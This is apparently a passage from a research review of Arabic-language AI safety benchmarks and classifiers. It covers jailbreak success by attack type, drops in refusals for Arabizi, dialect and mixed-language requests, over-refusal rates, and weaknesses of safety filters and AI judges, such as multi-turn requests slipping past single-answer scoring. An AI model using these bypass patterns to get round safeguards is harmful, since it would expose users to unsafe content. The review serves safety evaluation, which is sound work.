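| Criminal planning (7.6%) | 59 | 49 | 34 | 41 | 43 | 39 | 39 |
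| Suicide and self-harm (4.2%) | 62 | 53 | 24 | 56 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Controlled substances (12.2%) | 47 | 42 | 30 | 36 | 31 | 24 | 28 |
| Guns and illegal weapons (5.7%) | 46 | 24 | 9 | 24 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

Every model did worst on weapons. That category has only about 46 prompts, so the 2% scores of Mistral Saba (from the French company Mistral) and Command R7B Arabic (from the Canadian company Cohere) mean one safe answer each. Controlled substances, a category that also includes counterfeit goods and gambling, came next for most models. GPT-4o did worse on suicide and self-harm than on controlled substances, with safe answers to roughly 8 of 34 prompts. Fanar had the lowest score on Islamic and Arab culture, although its developers built it for Arabic speakers. ALLaM came second overall, and three of the paper's five authors had also worked on it.

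Even Claude gave unsafe answers to 32% of the ASAS prompts, while GPT-4 had failed on only about 4% of translated prompts in 2023. Most of this difference probably arises because the testers kept the prompts that had drawn unsafe answers, so ASAS is a collection of known weaknesses rather than a sample of what people ask. The paper does not say which models the testers attacked while writing the prompts, and those models would be at a disadvantage in the comparison.

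Strict labelling explains less of it, because extremely unsafe answers were more common than slightly or moderately unsafe ones and made up 62% of GPT-4o's failures. Human raters also make these labels somewhat more credible, since GPT-4o caught only about 22% of the unsafe answers when the researchers tried it as a judge.

Abed and colleagues also conclude that alignment in one language does not readily transfer to another. Their experiment cannot show this because it did not test the same attacks in English, where they might have worked just as well.

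Direct requests, coded requests and hypothetical scenarios were the most effective attacks, drawing unsafe answers more than 60% of the time. Jais 30B answered only 26% of the direct requests safely, which suggests that its safety tuning was weak even against undisguised requests. ALLaM was weak against storytelling and roleplay, giving unsafe answers 70% of the time.

The two multi-turn attacks, gradual escalation and the sudden switch, were the least effective. This seems to contradict Marx and Dunaiski, who found that conversations worked far more often than single prompts. ASAS's scoring method may explain the difference. These two attacks supply 46% of the prompts, which ASAS attributes to each attack needing several prompts. If the raters scored every turn, the innocent opening turns would have produced many easy safe answers and raised the models' overall scores.

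The figures on refusals are consistent with this explanation. The raters divided safe answers into helpful answers, justified refusals and unjustified refusals, which had no clear safety reason. Fanar had the highest rate of unjustified refusals, at 6.0% of its safe answers and 18.5% of its refusals. The figures were 2.6% and 6.5% for Claude, and 0.3% and 2.9% for Command R7B Arabic. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that refusals made up about a third of safe answers for Fanar, 40% for Claude and 10% for Command R7B Arabic. So most of the safe answers were helpful ones, and many of the prompts may not have called for a refusal. None of these percentages is a benign refusal rate (B).

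### Where translation goes wrong

Many language models refuse to translate harmful requests. If researchers drop the refused prompts, the translated test loses some of its most harmful ones and becomes easier. Abdelnasser and colleagues report that this happened to PGPrompts, an Arabic set of 754 harmful prompts translated from English.

SalamahBench translated its 8,270 Modern Standard Arabic prompts into five dialects and used a second model to check for cases where the translator had refused. The check found 157 refusals, about 0.4% of the translations, and retrying or switching to another translator resolved all but two. Losing all 157 would hardly have changed the overall results, but it could have affected the results for a small category if the refusals were concentrated there.

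In *FanarGuard*, Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025) translated the training data for Fanar's safety classifier into Arabic with Google Translate to avoid refusals. Three annotators then rated more than 200 translated pairs of prompts and answers, giving an average of 4.49 out of 5. Only one pair received a 1, from a single annotator, because the translation had turned "euthanasia" into "medical abortion". The next lowest scores went to two poems that had lost only their style.

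An average of 4.49 is good, but it hides the kind of error that matters most in a safety test, a fluent Arabic translation that changes the request. If one translation in 200 had this error, a test the size of MultiJail would contain one or two. That is few, but GPT-4's English and Arabic results on MultiJail differed by only eight answers.

Human translators can change a request too, sometimes on purpose. To make the Chinese questions relevant, Ashraf's team replaced the technology company Tencent with Almarai, a Saudi food company, and the Nanjing Massacre with the deadly football riot at Port Said Stadium in Egypt. Arabic speakers are more likely to ask about the new topics, but a model may know much less about them, so any difference in its answers may not be due to the language.

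Even a perfectly translated test covers only the harms in the original. To find harms specific to Arab societies, Fatehkia and colleagues started from answers that users of Fanar's chat service had flagged as conflicting with Arab norms. The subjects included family life, gender roles, religion, health and politics. One of their examples is a question about whether it is all right to eat frog meat. A model might reply that it is safe and a delicacy. That answer would pass any general safety standard, but it conflicts with dietary norms in many Arabic-speaking societies. Religious knowledge is another gap. On *IslamTrust*, which tests agreement with Islamic ethical principles, the best model scored 71% in Arabic and 62% in English.

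Whether such answers belong in a safety test is debatable. Abdelnasser and colleagues count politically sensitive questions as a limitation of the Ashraf dataset because these questions fit no recognised hazard category. A quarter of ASAS concerns religion and culture, so a model's overall score combines answers that offend religious or cultural norms with answers that help someone build weapons. Separate scores for the two would be more useful.

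Tests written by Arabic speakers also have gaps, including in their coverage of the most serious harms. Of the six Arabic datasets that Abdelnasser's team compared, only one, derived largely from translated benchmarks, covers weapons of mass destruction, and none covers child sexual exploitation. The team translated English prompts from the ClearHarm dataset to cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. People who write prompts for a general study will rarely think of such requests, and those who do may not know enough to make them realistic. Translation is probably still the better method for these subjects.

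No study has compared models' responses to two versions of the same harmful requests, one written by Arabic speakers and one translated. The closest substitute is the Ashraf dataset, where the same models answered translated general questions and regional questions written in Arabic. Under the original checklists, the regional questions drew far more harmful answers. After the Jais 2 team corrected the scoring, the team's largest model did better on the regional questions than on the general ones. Whether the Arabic-written questions seemed harder therefore depended on the scoring.

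The prompts written by Arabic speakers also contain little everyday Arabic. AraTrust is mostly in MSA, and ASAS is entirely in MSA. AraSafe's participants could write in their own dialects, but an automatic tool classed 84% of the prompts as MSA, and a manual check of 500 put the figure near 90%. The tool's dialect labels look unreliable, since it found almost twice as many Gulf prompts as Egyptian and Sudanese ones, although 82 of the 110 participants came from Egypt or Sudan.

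## The same request in dialect, Arabizi and mixed language

A few experiments have tested everyday forms of Arabic by sending the same model one harmful request written in several ways, such as in MSA, a dialect and Arabizi.

Models refuse far less often when requests are written in Arabizi, but mostly because they misunderstand the request, and few of their answers are harmful. Switching from Modern Standard Arabic to a dialect usually changes the attack success rate by a few percentage points, though the change is much larger for some kinds of harm. The evidence on mixed language is limited and contradictory.

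### Arabizi in 2024

In *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi*, Al Ghanim, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment with 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public English test set. They had GPT-3.5 translate the requests into MSA and then proofread the results. Next, they mechanically converted the Arabic into Arabizi with digits, Arabizi without digits, and transliteration, a system with accented letters that mainly learners and linguists use. They sent all the versions to GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, both now old models.

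The researchers read the answers themselves because an automatic judge could easily misclassify replies to Arabizi requests. One model, when asked about making a bomb, gave instructions for what was apparently an Egyptian dessert of that name. In the table, "refused" includes answers that warned against the act or offered a harmless alternative, and "only translated" means the model converted or translated the request without answering it.

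| Model and form | Refused | Only translated | Misunderstood | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, English | 99% | 0% | 1% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4, MSA | 95% | 0% | 2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4, Arabizi with digits | 17% | 18% | 61% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4, Arabizi without digits | 32% | 11% | 46% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4, transliteration | 36% | 23% | 29% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, MSA | 99% | 0% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Arabizi with digits | 45% | 1% | 52% | 1.9% |
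| Claude 3 Sonnet, Arabizi without digits | 61% | 2% | 33% | 4.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, transliteration | 90% | 0% | 7% | 2.9% |

GPT-4's refusals fell from 95% in MSA to 17% in Arabizi with digits, yet it gave only five more unsafe answers out of 520. A tester who counted every non-refusal as a successful attack would have reported an 83% success rate for Arabizi with digits. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers more often in the forms it understood better, which suggests that some of its apparent safety came from misunderstanding requests.

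Besides Latin letters, a known technique for steering how an answer begins also raised the rate of unsafe answers. With that technique, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to about 6% of the MSA prompts, a higher rate than for Arabizi with digits, although the paper's abstract describes MSA as robust even when combined with the technique.

To explain the results, Al Ghanim and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate particular words with particular responses. When they asked GPT-4 in MSA for fake news, it refused but introduced itself as a Google assistant. Claude often refused transliterated requests on copyright grounds, although the requests, including one for a blog post about friendship, had nothing to do with copyright. In some cases, changing or adding a few words turned a refusal into an unsafe answer.

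These examples fit the hypothesis but are weak evidence for it, because the researchers found them by trying prompts by hand and could not inspect either model's training. The researchers also suggest that a separate filter may have produced the copyright replies. Whatever the cause, the friendship example makes Claude's 90% refusal rate in transliteration less reassuring. At least 14% of those refusals cited copyright, and the study did not measure over-refusal.

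As a defence, the team added a system prompt telling GPT-4 to work out the standard Arabic and translate it before answering. Unsafe answers to transliterated requests fell from 12.1% to 0.8%, and refusals rose from 36% to 83%.

### Lost refusals in newer open models

In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) repeated the comparison in November 2026 with 200 AdvBench requests and ten open-weight models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. On average, the models refused 93.2% of the requests in Arabic and 25.4% in Arabizi.

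Answers that addressed the request without refusing it were about equally common in Arabic script (5.6%) and Arabizi (5.0%). Off-topic text replaced most of the lost refusals, rising from 1.2% in Arabic script to 64.2% in Arabizi. Many of the on-topic answers were also harmless. A second AI judge found specific, usable harmful content in at most 4.5% of any model's answers to Arabizi or to the study's two comparison forms, Hindi in Latin letters and English with digits in place of letters. Bin Safi cut the answers off at 96 tokens, which leaves little room for detailed instructions, but the rate stayed at or below 4.0% in a check with 256 tokens.

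The drop varied widely between models. The refusal rate of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B fell from 94% to 5%, while that of Google's Gemma-3-27B fell from 97% to 74%. Size cannot fully explain the difference, because the much smaller Gemma-3-1B still refused 56% of the Arabizi requests.

Bin Safi tested whether the models could read Arabizi by giving them an Arabizi request and four similar English sentences, and measuring which sentence they ranked as the most likely meaning. Qwen3-4B chose correctly 56.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so it could identify the meaning of many requests that it failed to refuse. Bin Safi then asked models to decode a request before answering it. Refusals increased in 11 of 15 combinations of model and writing form, and specific harmful content appeared in no more than 2% of answers.

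GPT-4's results in 2024 suggested that models would give more harmful answers as they got better at understanding Arabizi, while the decoding experiment suggests that they would mostly go back to refusing. The decoding experiment is newer and seems more relevant to current models, although Bin Safi tested no frontier systems.

Evidence from Urdu, another language written in Arabic script, is mixed. Bin Safi cites a 2026 study by Jamil and Rafi that found a similar loss of refusals in Roman Urdu (Urdu in Latin letters). *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) tested how consistently models label Urdu text, mainly for hate speech, and found the fewest unstable labels in Roman Urdu and in Roman Urdu mixed with English. The paper suggests that these forms share more words and tokens with English.

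The Urdu labelling result is weak evidence about jailbreaks. It comes from comparing different datasets rather than the same sentences in two scripts, and the mixed-language dataset has labels for emotions instead of harm. A model that labels a sentence correctly may still answer a harmful request in the same script. The paper calls the pattern suggestive.

Both Arabizi experiments are also limited by starting from machine-translated Arabic, which was MSA in Al Ghanim's study and probably in Bin Safi's too. People mostly use Arabizi to write in dialect, so neither experiment tested quite what an Egyptian or Moroccan user would type.

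### Five dialects in SalamahBench

The most detailed evidence on dialect comes from SalamahBench. In the September 2026 version, Abdelnasser and colleagues present each of the 8,270 prompts in MSA and in Egyptian, Syrian, Lebanese, Saudi and Moroccan Arabic, for a total of 49,620.

The team drew on nine existing datasets and added 100 prompts about defamation, which those datasets hardly covered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 screened the prompts for harm. Human reviewers then settled disagreements between the two models, removed prompts that were not harmful, and checked the categories. The test has eleven named categories and an "Others" group that holds 42% of the prompts. It leaves out unqualified professional advice because a disclaimer can make such advice acceptable, and automatic classifiers do not reliably check for disclaimers.

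Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash translated the MSA versions into dialect, then criticised and revised its own drafts. Native speakers have so far checked only 120 of the Egyptian translations. These scored 4.98 out of 5 for preserving the harmful intent and 4.59 for being authentic Egyptian rather than MSA with a few dialect words. The team is extending the checks to the other four dialects.

Some of the source prompts were originally in dialect. The original datasets often did not record which dialect, so the team converted these prompts to MSA and had Gemini produce new dialect versions. This treated every prompt the same way, but it replaced real speakers' wording with Gemini's. Gemini's dialect is probably tidier and more regularly spelled than what people type, so SalamahBench may underestimate how much real dialect affects a model.

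### Separating a general shift from a change in one category

Abdelnasser's team uses a safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, to label each model's answers, and counts both "unsafe" and "controversial" answers as failures. The team calculates the model's ASR in each of the eleven named categories, then averages the eleven rates. This *macro-averaged ASR* gives every category equal weight, regardless of how many prompts it contains, and excludes "Others".

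Two measures then describe what happens in a dialect:

- *Dialect Shift* (DS) is the macro-averaged ASR in the dialect minus the macro-averaged ASR in MSA.
- *Category-Specific Dialect Deviation* (CSDD) is the change in one category's ASR between MSA and the dialect, minus the Dialect Shift.

A positive DS means that the model is less safe in the dialect overall. A positive CSDD means that a category got worse by more than the average category did, or improved by less. The results for Fanar 2 show how this works in Saudi Arabic:

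| Fanar 2 | ASR in MSA | ASR in Saudi Arabic | Change (points) | CSDD (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eleven categories | 11.4% | 12.9% | +1.5 (the DS) | – |
| Intellectual property | 30.1% | 42.2% | +12.0 | +10.5 |
| Violent crimes | 8.4% | 11.8% | +3.3 | +1.8 |
| Privacy | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Hate | 8.2% | 6.2% | −2.0 | −3.5 |

(Some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.)

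Fanar's average ASR rose by only 1.5 points, but its ASR on intellectual property, which includes copyright violations and business secrets, rose by 12. Subtracting the average rise gives a CSDD of 10.5. A category can have a negative CSDD without becoming safer. Fanar was exactly as safe on privacy in both varieties, but its CSDD for privacy is negative because its average ASR rose. The eleven deviations always add up to zero, so a large positive value in one category forces negative values elsewhere.

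Equal weighting also gives small categories a lot of influence. Intellectual property, with 166 prompts, counts as much as hate, with 1,046. The 12-point rise in intellectual property, divided by the eleven categories, accounts for about 1.1 points of the 1.5-point shift in the average. The other ten categories rose by less than half a point on average.

That rise reflects 34 intellectual-property prompts that drew a flagged answer only in Saudi Arabic and 14 that drew one only in MSA, a net difference of 20. The increase is statistically significant after correction for the many comparisons, but the CSDD of 10.5 is not. The overall shift therefore does not show that Fanar is generally easier to misuse in Saudi Arabic.

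### Four models in six varieties

Abdelnasser and colleagues ran the full test on three Arabic models and on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, a general multilingual model. Karnak 1, an Arabic model from the Applied Innovation Center, is the largest of the four.

| Model | Average ASR, MSA | Average ASR, dialects | Dialect Shift (points) | Largest rise reported in one category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 (7B) | 7.4% | 6.6% | −1.6 to +0.9 | Intellectual property, 22.9% to 40.4% (Moroccan) |
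| Fanar 2 (27B) | 11.4% | 12.9% | +1.1 to +2.2 | Intellectual property, 30.1% to 42.2% (Saudi) |
| Karnak 1 (41B) | 21.5% | 25.4% | +2.6 to +5.1 | Weapons of mass destruction, 42.9% to 59.3% (Lebanese) |
| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | 1.3% | 3.4% to 5.9%, depending on dialect | +2.0 to +4.6 | Intellectual property, 3.0% to 33.1% (highest dialect) |

ALLaM's ASR shows no clear overall shift, with an average change of −0.8 points across the five dialects (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +0.1). However, there were large changes in opposite directions in two categories. ASR on intellectual property rose in every dialect, while ASR on weapons of mass destruction fell from 19.5% in MSA to an average of 11.4% in the dialects. ALLaM may have recognised the dialect requests as harmful more often, or understood them less well.

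Karnak's results are more worrying because its average shift of +3.9 points is the largest among the three Arabic models, and the increases are spread over several kinds of harm. In Moroccan Arabic, its ASR on non-violent crimes rose from 23.2% to 34.0%. In every dialect, more than half of its answers on weapons of mass destruction counted as failures, though the rate was already high in MSA, at 42.9%.

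Qwen 3.8 was much safer overall. Counting every prompt equally, including "Others", its ASR was 1.4% in MSA and between 2.5% and 3.6% in the dialects. Almost all of the serious deterioration was in intellectual property, where ASR rose from 3.0% in MSA to between 17.5% and 33.1% in the dialects. Privacy stayed between 0.2% and 0.5%. A 30-point rise in one of eleven categories adds 2.7 points to the macro-average.

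The size of Qwen's shift also depends on the classifier. For Moroccan prompts, Qwen3Guard gives an ASR of 3.6% and Meta's Llama Guard 4 gives 3.0%, both well above their figures for MSA. A third classifier, PolyGuard, gives 0.5%, below its MSA figure, but it missed most of the answers that humans had labeled unsafe.

Among the three Arabic models, ASR depended more on the model than on the dialect. ALLaM had the lowest average ASR and Karnak the highest in all six varieties. They were 14 points apart in MSA, while the largest shift for any dialect was 5.1 points. *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026) also found low rates in other systems, with unsafe answers to between 0.2% and 4.6% of harmful dialect prompts across seven models.

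The team tested three more models in MSA only. The average ASR was 4.5% for Falcon H1R, 10.3% for Fanar 1 and 26.1% for the 8-billion-parameter Jais 2. Falcon refused 94.6% of the prompts, but SalamahBench has no harmless prompts to check for over-refusal. Fanar's newer version was slightly less safe than the older one on average. Its ASR on intellectual property fell from 54.8% to 30.1%, but its rates for violent crimes and hate more than doubled.

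SalamahBench tests requests in dialect, but few of the answers it tests are in dialect. Human annotators examined 1,440 answers from ALLaM, Fanar and Karnak, split evenly among the six varieties of prompt, and found that 98.5% were in MSA. Of the 22 in a dialect, 15 were Moroccan, and ALLaM wrote 13 of them.

Nearly all the replies the classifier judged were in MSA, so errors in classifying dialect are unlikely to explain the shifts between varieties. For the same reason, the results may not apply to models that reply in the user's dialect, as newer Arabic models increasingly can.

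### Arabic mixed with English or French

Research on other languages gives some reason to expect that mixing languages weakens refusals. *Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (Yoo, Yang and Lee, 2025) found that harmful requests combining several languages could lead models to give undesirable answers.

For Arabic with English, the main figures come from Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*. They generated prompts with Arabic grammar in which about 60% of the content was Arabic and 40% English, and compared them with the original English prompts. One set covered general harms, and a smaller one covered subjects sensitive in a particular culture, such as religious marginalisation in Arabic-speaking societies. GPT-4o judged the answers of three small open models:

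| Model | General, original | General, mixed | Local, original | Local, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4B (Microsoft) | 5% | 70% | 30% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 32% | 42% | 77% | 91% |
| Mistral 7B (Mistral) | 16% | 77% | 70% | 81% |

These increases are very large, but they do not isolate the effect of mixing languages. The comparison is with English, so part of each increase may come from the Arabic alone. Separating the two effects would have required a version of the prompts entirely in Arabic. The two columns may also be based on different numbers of prompts or answers, because the original rates for general harms correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 74 and the mixed rates do not.

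Mixing the English with German raised the attack success rate on general harms for the Phi model from 8% to 84%, a larger increase than with Arabic, so the results don't suggest that Arabic is a special case.

A more recent study of speech, *SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026), found a much smaller effect. It tested nine models that accept spoken requests in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The average jailbreak success rate was 16.4% for requests in a single language, 17.0% for requests that mixed English with another language, and 20.9% for mixed requests in which neither language was English. Refusals fell by more than jailbreak success rose, from 81.5% to 69.8%, because the models also gave more evasive or irrelevant answers.

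The two studies differ too much for an average of their results to mean much. Ceccatelli's team used newer models and counted irrelevant answers separately, so its estimate is more credible, but it did not test Arabic. The effect of mixing Arabic and English on current models is therefore unknown, and the very large increases in Banerjee's study are a poor guide to it.

The rise for pairs without English could matter in North Africa, where people often mix Arabic with French. No published study appears to have tested harmful requests in Moroccan Darija mixed with French. *GemMaroc* (2025) describes a version of Google's Gemma developed for Darija that matched the best published score on a Darija knowledge test, but it lists dialogue safety among its future work.

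For now, the best evidence on Darija is the Moroccan part of SalamahBench, which contains no deliberate mixing with French. Moroccan was the worst variety for ALLaM's average ASR and for Qwen's overall ASR, but it produced Fanar's smallest shift. Native speakers have not yet checked any of these prompts, so some of the differences may come from how Gemini writes Moroccan Arabic rather than how Moroccans write it.

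## Arabic safety classifiers as filters and as judges

SalamahBench's main dialect results depend on how Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier from Alibaba, labelled the answers. A chat service can also use Qwen3Guard to block answers before users see them. If the classifier misses a harmful Arabic answer in a chat service, the user receives it. In a test, the same error makes the published attack success rate (ASR) too low, which gives the developer less reason to fix the model. If the classifier flags a harmless answer, the service blocks it, and the test makes the model look less safe than it is.

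Each way of filtering in a chat service has a drawback. An *input filter* has to predict from the prompt alone whether the answer would be harmful, so it may block prompts that the model would have handled well. A *whole-answer filter* has the most context, but the user has to wait for the complete reply. A *token-by-token filter* lets the user start reading at once, but it has to classify the text with less context, and part of a harmful answer may already be on the screen when the filter stops it.

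Qwen3Guard comes in two versions, one for finished text and one that updates its label at every token. Abdelnasser and colleagues used the version for finished text, so their results do not show how well token-by-token filtering works in Arabic.

### How FanarGuard learned to score answers

FanarGuard, the classifier from Fanar's developers, takes a prompt and its answer as input. It scores the answer from 1 to 5 separately for harmlessness and for fit with Arab cultural norms, rather than giving a yes or no.

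To train it, Fatehkia and colleagues first collected about 377,000 English prompt-answer pairs from public datasets, mostly about safety, and translated them into Arabic. Public data on cultural norms was scarce, so they had language models write 22,264 prompts on sensitive topics. Other models then answered these prompts under one of two system prompts, which asked them either to respect Arab and Middle Eastern values or to reflect Western liberal ones. This produced about 134,000 English pairs, which the team also translated. They then added pairs from the safety data for which an Arab and a Western answer would probably differ.

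A panel of language models from the Qwen, Gemma and Command R families then scored the pairs. The team averaged the models' scores for harmlessness but took the lowest for cultural fit, so one low score was enough to give an answer a low cultural rating. The panel scored each pair in only one language, and the team copied that score to the translation even if the translation had changed the meaning.

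Most answers scored 4 or higher, so a filter trained on them could have done well by giving everything a high score. The team therefore discarded many high-scoring pairs. That left 434,000 pairs for cultural fit and 468,000 for harmlessness, of which about 374,000 went into training. The team then trained three models, with about 0.4, 2 and 4 billion parameters, to predict the panel's two scores.

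Whoever runs the filter chooses the score below which it blocks an answer. An answer that scores 3.4 for harmlessness passes if the threshold is 3 and fails if it is 3.5, so a homework app for children could be stricter than a tool for lawyers without retraining. However, the harmlessness and cultural scores overlap, because the panel's instructions for harmlessness also told the judges to consider respect for Arab culture and Islamic values. A service that wants only general safety therefore cannot get it by ignoring the cultural score.

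### How good FanarGuard's scores are

Three human raters, two in Egypt and one in Sudan, helped test the cultural score, although no human raters scored the training data. The three rated 1,448 answers to 1,008 prompts, most of which came from Fanar users' complaints about culturally unsuitable answers. About a quarter of the answers scored below 3. The share was around 20% for Fanar and ALLaM and 30% to 37% for the general-purpose models.

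The largest FanarGuard model's cultural scores were off by 0.79 points on average, compared with 0.80 for human raters. Fatehkia and colleagues conclude that the filter agrees with people better than people agree with each other. But the comparison favours the filter, because its error is measured against the average of all three raters, while each rater's error is measured against the average of the other two, which is less stable. A filter can also keep its average error low by avoiding extreme scores. The intraclass correlation, a measure of consistency on which 1 is perfect, was 0.64 for the human raters and 0.54 for the filter. The filter seems to be somewhat less reliable than a person, but more reliable than the models that supplied its training scores, which averaged 0.38.

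For general safety, the team used five public English tests and Arabic translations of them. The measure was F1, which combines two quantities. *Precision* is the share of flagged answers that are really harmful, and *recall* is the share of harmful answers that the filter flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A filter that flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision, and F1 penalises it for that.

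| Filter | Parameters | F1, English | F1, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| MD-Judge | 7 billion | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| FanarGuard (medium) | 2 billion | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| FanarGuard (large) | 4 billion | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| PolyGuard (Ministral version) | 8 billion | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| PolyGuard (Qwen version) | 7 billion | 0.78 | 0.81 |

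FanarGuard's best-known result is for English, where it scored 0.84 against 0.86 for the best larger filter. In Arabic, it did about as well as PolyGuard, a multilingual filter which has far more parameters. WildGuard and MD-Judge, the two best English filters, did too badly in Arabic for a company to reuse them safely. FanarGuard's scores probably overstate how well it would do on unfamiliar answers, because two of the five tests come from collections that also supplied some of its training data.

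*Fanar 2.0* describes the 4-billion-parameter version of FanarGuard as the Fanar platform's moderation filter, and outside developers can use FanarGuard through Fanar's API. The Jais web service also had filters when Ashraf's team tested it in 2024.

FanarGuard needs an answer to score, so it cannot block a prompt before the chat model processes it. It also scores only one prompt and one answer at a time, so an attacker who spreads a harmful request over several turns could get answers that look acceptable on their own.

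### Recognising harmful prompts in dialect

An input filter has to recognise a harmful request in whatever variety of Arabic the user types. *ArabicDialectSafety* tests this with 24,051 prompts in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) and five dialects. Over six weeks, paid writers in four regional teams wrote harmful requests about self-harm, violence, harassment, bullying, hate speech, fraud and adult content. They also wrote harmless questions on some of the same subjects, such as a Syrian prompt about the difference between a compliment and harassment.

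Before discussing their disagreements, the annotators reached a *kappa* of 0.88 on whether a prompt was safe. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

The researchers trained three classifiers on 70% of the prompts and tested them on 4,810 others. The best was MARBERTv2, a small model pretrained on about a billion Arabic tweets, many in dialect. Its F1, averaged over the safe and unsafe labels, was 0.95. A much simpler method that uses only words and fragments of words reached 0.93, so vocabulary alone was enough to classify most of the prompts correctly.

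Four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including versions of Fanar and Jais, did much worse when given a few examples and no training. Their F1 scores were between 0.70 and 0.74. They labelled 81% to 84% of the prompts correctly, but a program that labelled every prompt unsafe would do almost as well, because about 80% of the dataset is unsafe.

MARBERTv2's results varied by dialect:

| Variety | Test prompts | F1, safe or unsafe | F1, kind of harm |
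|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | 2,328 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Syrian | 1,030 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Egyptian | 438 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Palestinian | 348 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Algerian | 193 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Moroccan | 469 | 0.85 | 0.69 |

Moroccan Arabic was clearly the hardest dialect. The researchers suspect that Arabic models see too little North African text in pretraining. A shortage of examples is unlikely to be the reason, since the dataset has more Moroccan prompts than Egyptian, Palestinian or Algerian ones. The high Algerian score, an F1 of 0.95 on the safe-or-unsafe task, is weak evidence against the pretraining explanation because the Algerian prompts were an easier test. All the harmless Algerian prompts are about adult subjects and none of the harmful ones are, so a classifier only has to recognise the topic. The same is true of the Palestinian prompts.

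The Moroccan prompts include harmless questions about self-harm, violence and harassment, which a filter is most likely to block by mistake. The MSA and Syrian prompts do too, but MARBERTv2 still scored 0.96 on both. The weakness in Moroccan therefore looks real, while the high scores in Algerian and Palestinian are weak evidence that a filter would work well there.

All of these scores may overstate how well the classifiers would work in real use. The training and test prompts came from the same small group of writers, so a classifier could have learned those writers' habits.

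### Seven chat models and a lenient judge

The researchers also sent 500 of the harmful prompts to seven chat models and had GPT-5.2 label the answers as safe or unsafe:

| Model | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.6% |
| Fanar v2 | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 0.2% |

A person then labelled 242 of the answers without relying on GPT-5.2's labels. The two sets of labels matched on 77.7% of these answers, with a kappa of 0.44, which is only moderate agreement. *ArabicDialectSafety* reports that the judge tended to miss unsafe answers and describes the rates as conservative.

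GPT-5.2 may have greatly undercounted unsafe answers. It flagged only 60 of the 3,500 answers in the experiment. Given that total, 77.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.44 are possible only if the person labelled about 70 or more of the 242 answers in the human check unsafe, including more than 30 that GPT-5.2 had passed. If the passed answers in this sample were typical, about a fifth of all the answers would be unsafe, compared with the 1.7% that GPT-5.2 flagged. The sample may have contained an unusual number of borderline answers, so a fifth is not a reliable estimate. But the human check gives little support to the conclusion that these models are almost always safe in dialect.

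### Checking classifiers against people

Abdelnasser and colleagues ran the most thorough check of Arabic classifiers. Two experts labelled each of 1,440 answers from ALLaM, Fanar and Karnak, and a third person settled disagreements. The first two agreed on whether an answer was safe 85.8% of the time. The final labels were 610 unsafe and 830 safe.

| Classifier | Correct labels | Unsafe answers found | Safe answers wrongly flagged |
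|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 84.7% | 89.0% | 18% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65.3% | 23.4% | 4% |
| PolyGuard | 59.0% | 6.7% | 3% |
| Majority vote of the three | 67.8% | 28.5% | 3% |
| Labelling everything safe | 57.6% | 0% | 0% |

(The last column is a calculation from the paper's other figures.)

The last row shows why the share of correct labels can mislead. PolyGuard labelled 59.0% correctly, which is hardly better than having no classifier. The majority vote did worse than Qwen3Guard alone because the two weaker classifiers could outvote it.

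Qwen3Guard found most of the unsafe answers but flagged many safe ones too. On child sexual exploitation, it wrongly flagged more than a third of the safe answers, and labelling every answer safe would have been slightly more accurate. It was worse at recognising refusals, where 72.6% of its labels were correct. SalamahBench's refusal rates, such as the 94.6% for Falcon H1R, are therefore less certain than its ASRs.

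PolyGuard's result is surprising because the same Qwen version had an F1 of 0.81 on the Arabic translations in FanarGuard's tests. The difference may come from the test data. The translated tests were originally in English, and one belongs to the collection that PolyGuard's developers used to make its training set. The SalamahBench answers came from Arabic chat models with some safety tuning, so the harm in them may be less obvious.

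FanarGuard also did less well on this material. The team tested it on 120 of the answers, counting any score below 3 as unsafe. It labelled 84.2% of them correctly, but 80% were safe, and it found only 7 of the 24 unsafe ones. With so few unsafe answers in the test, the true share it catches could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. A higher threshold would probably have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms, so these results apply only to a threshold of 3.

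Arabic chat models worked poorly as judges. The team asked ALLaM, Fanar and Karnak to label each answer as safe, unsafe, controversial or a refusal. Karnak labeled 59.3% of the answers correctly, ALLaM 51.3% and Fanar 47.0%. Fanar labeled 65.6% of Karnak's answers correctly but only 38.3% of its own. These figures are not comparable with those in the table above, because choosing among four labels is harder than choosing between two.

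### What the choice of classifier does to a result

The same team ran each classifier on all 49,620 answers from each of the three models. The answers were identical every time, so only the judge changed:

| Judge | ALLaM 2 | Fanar 2 | Karnak 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
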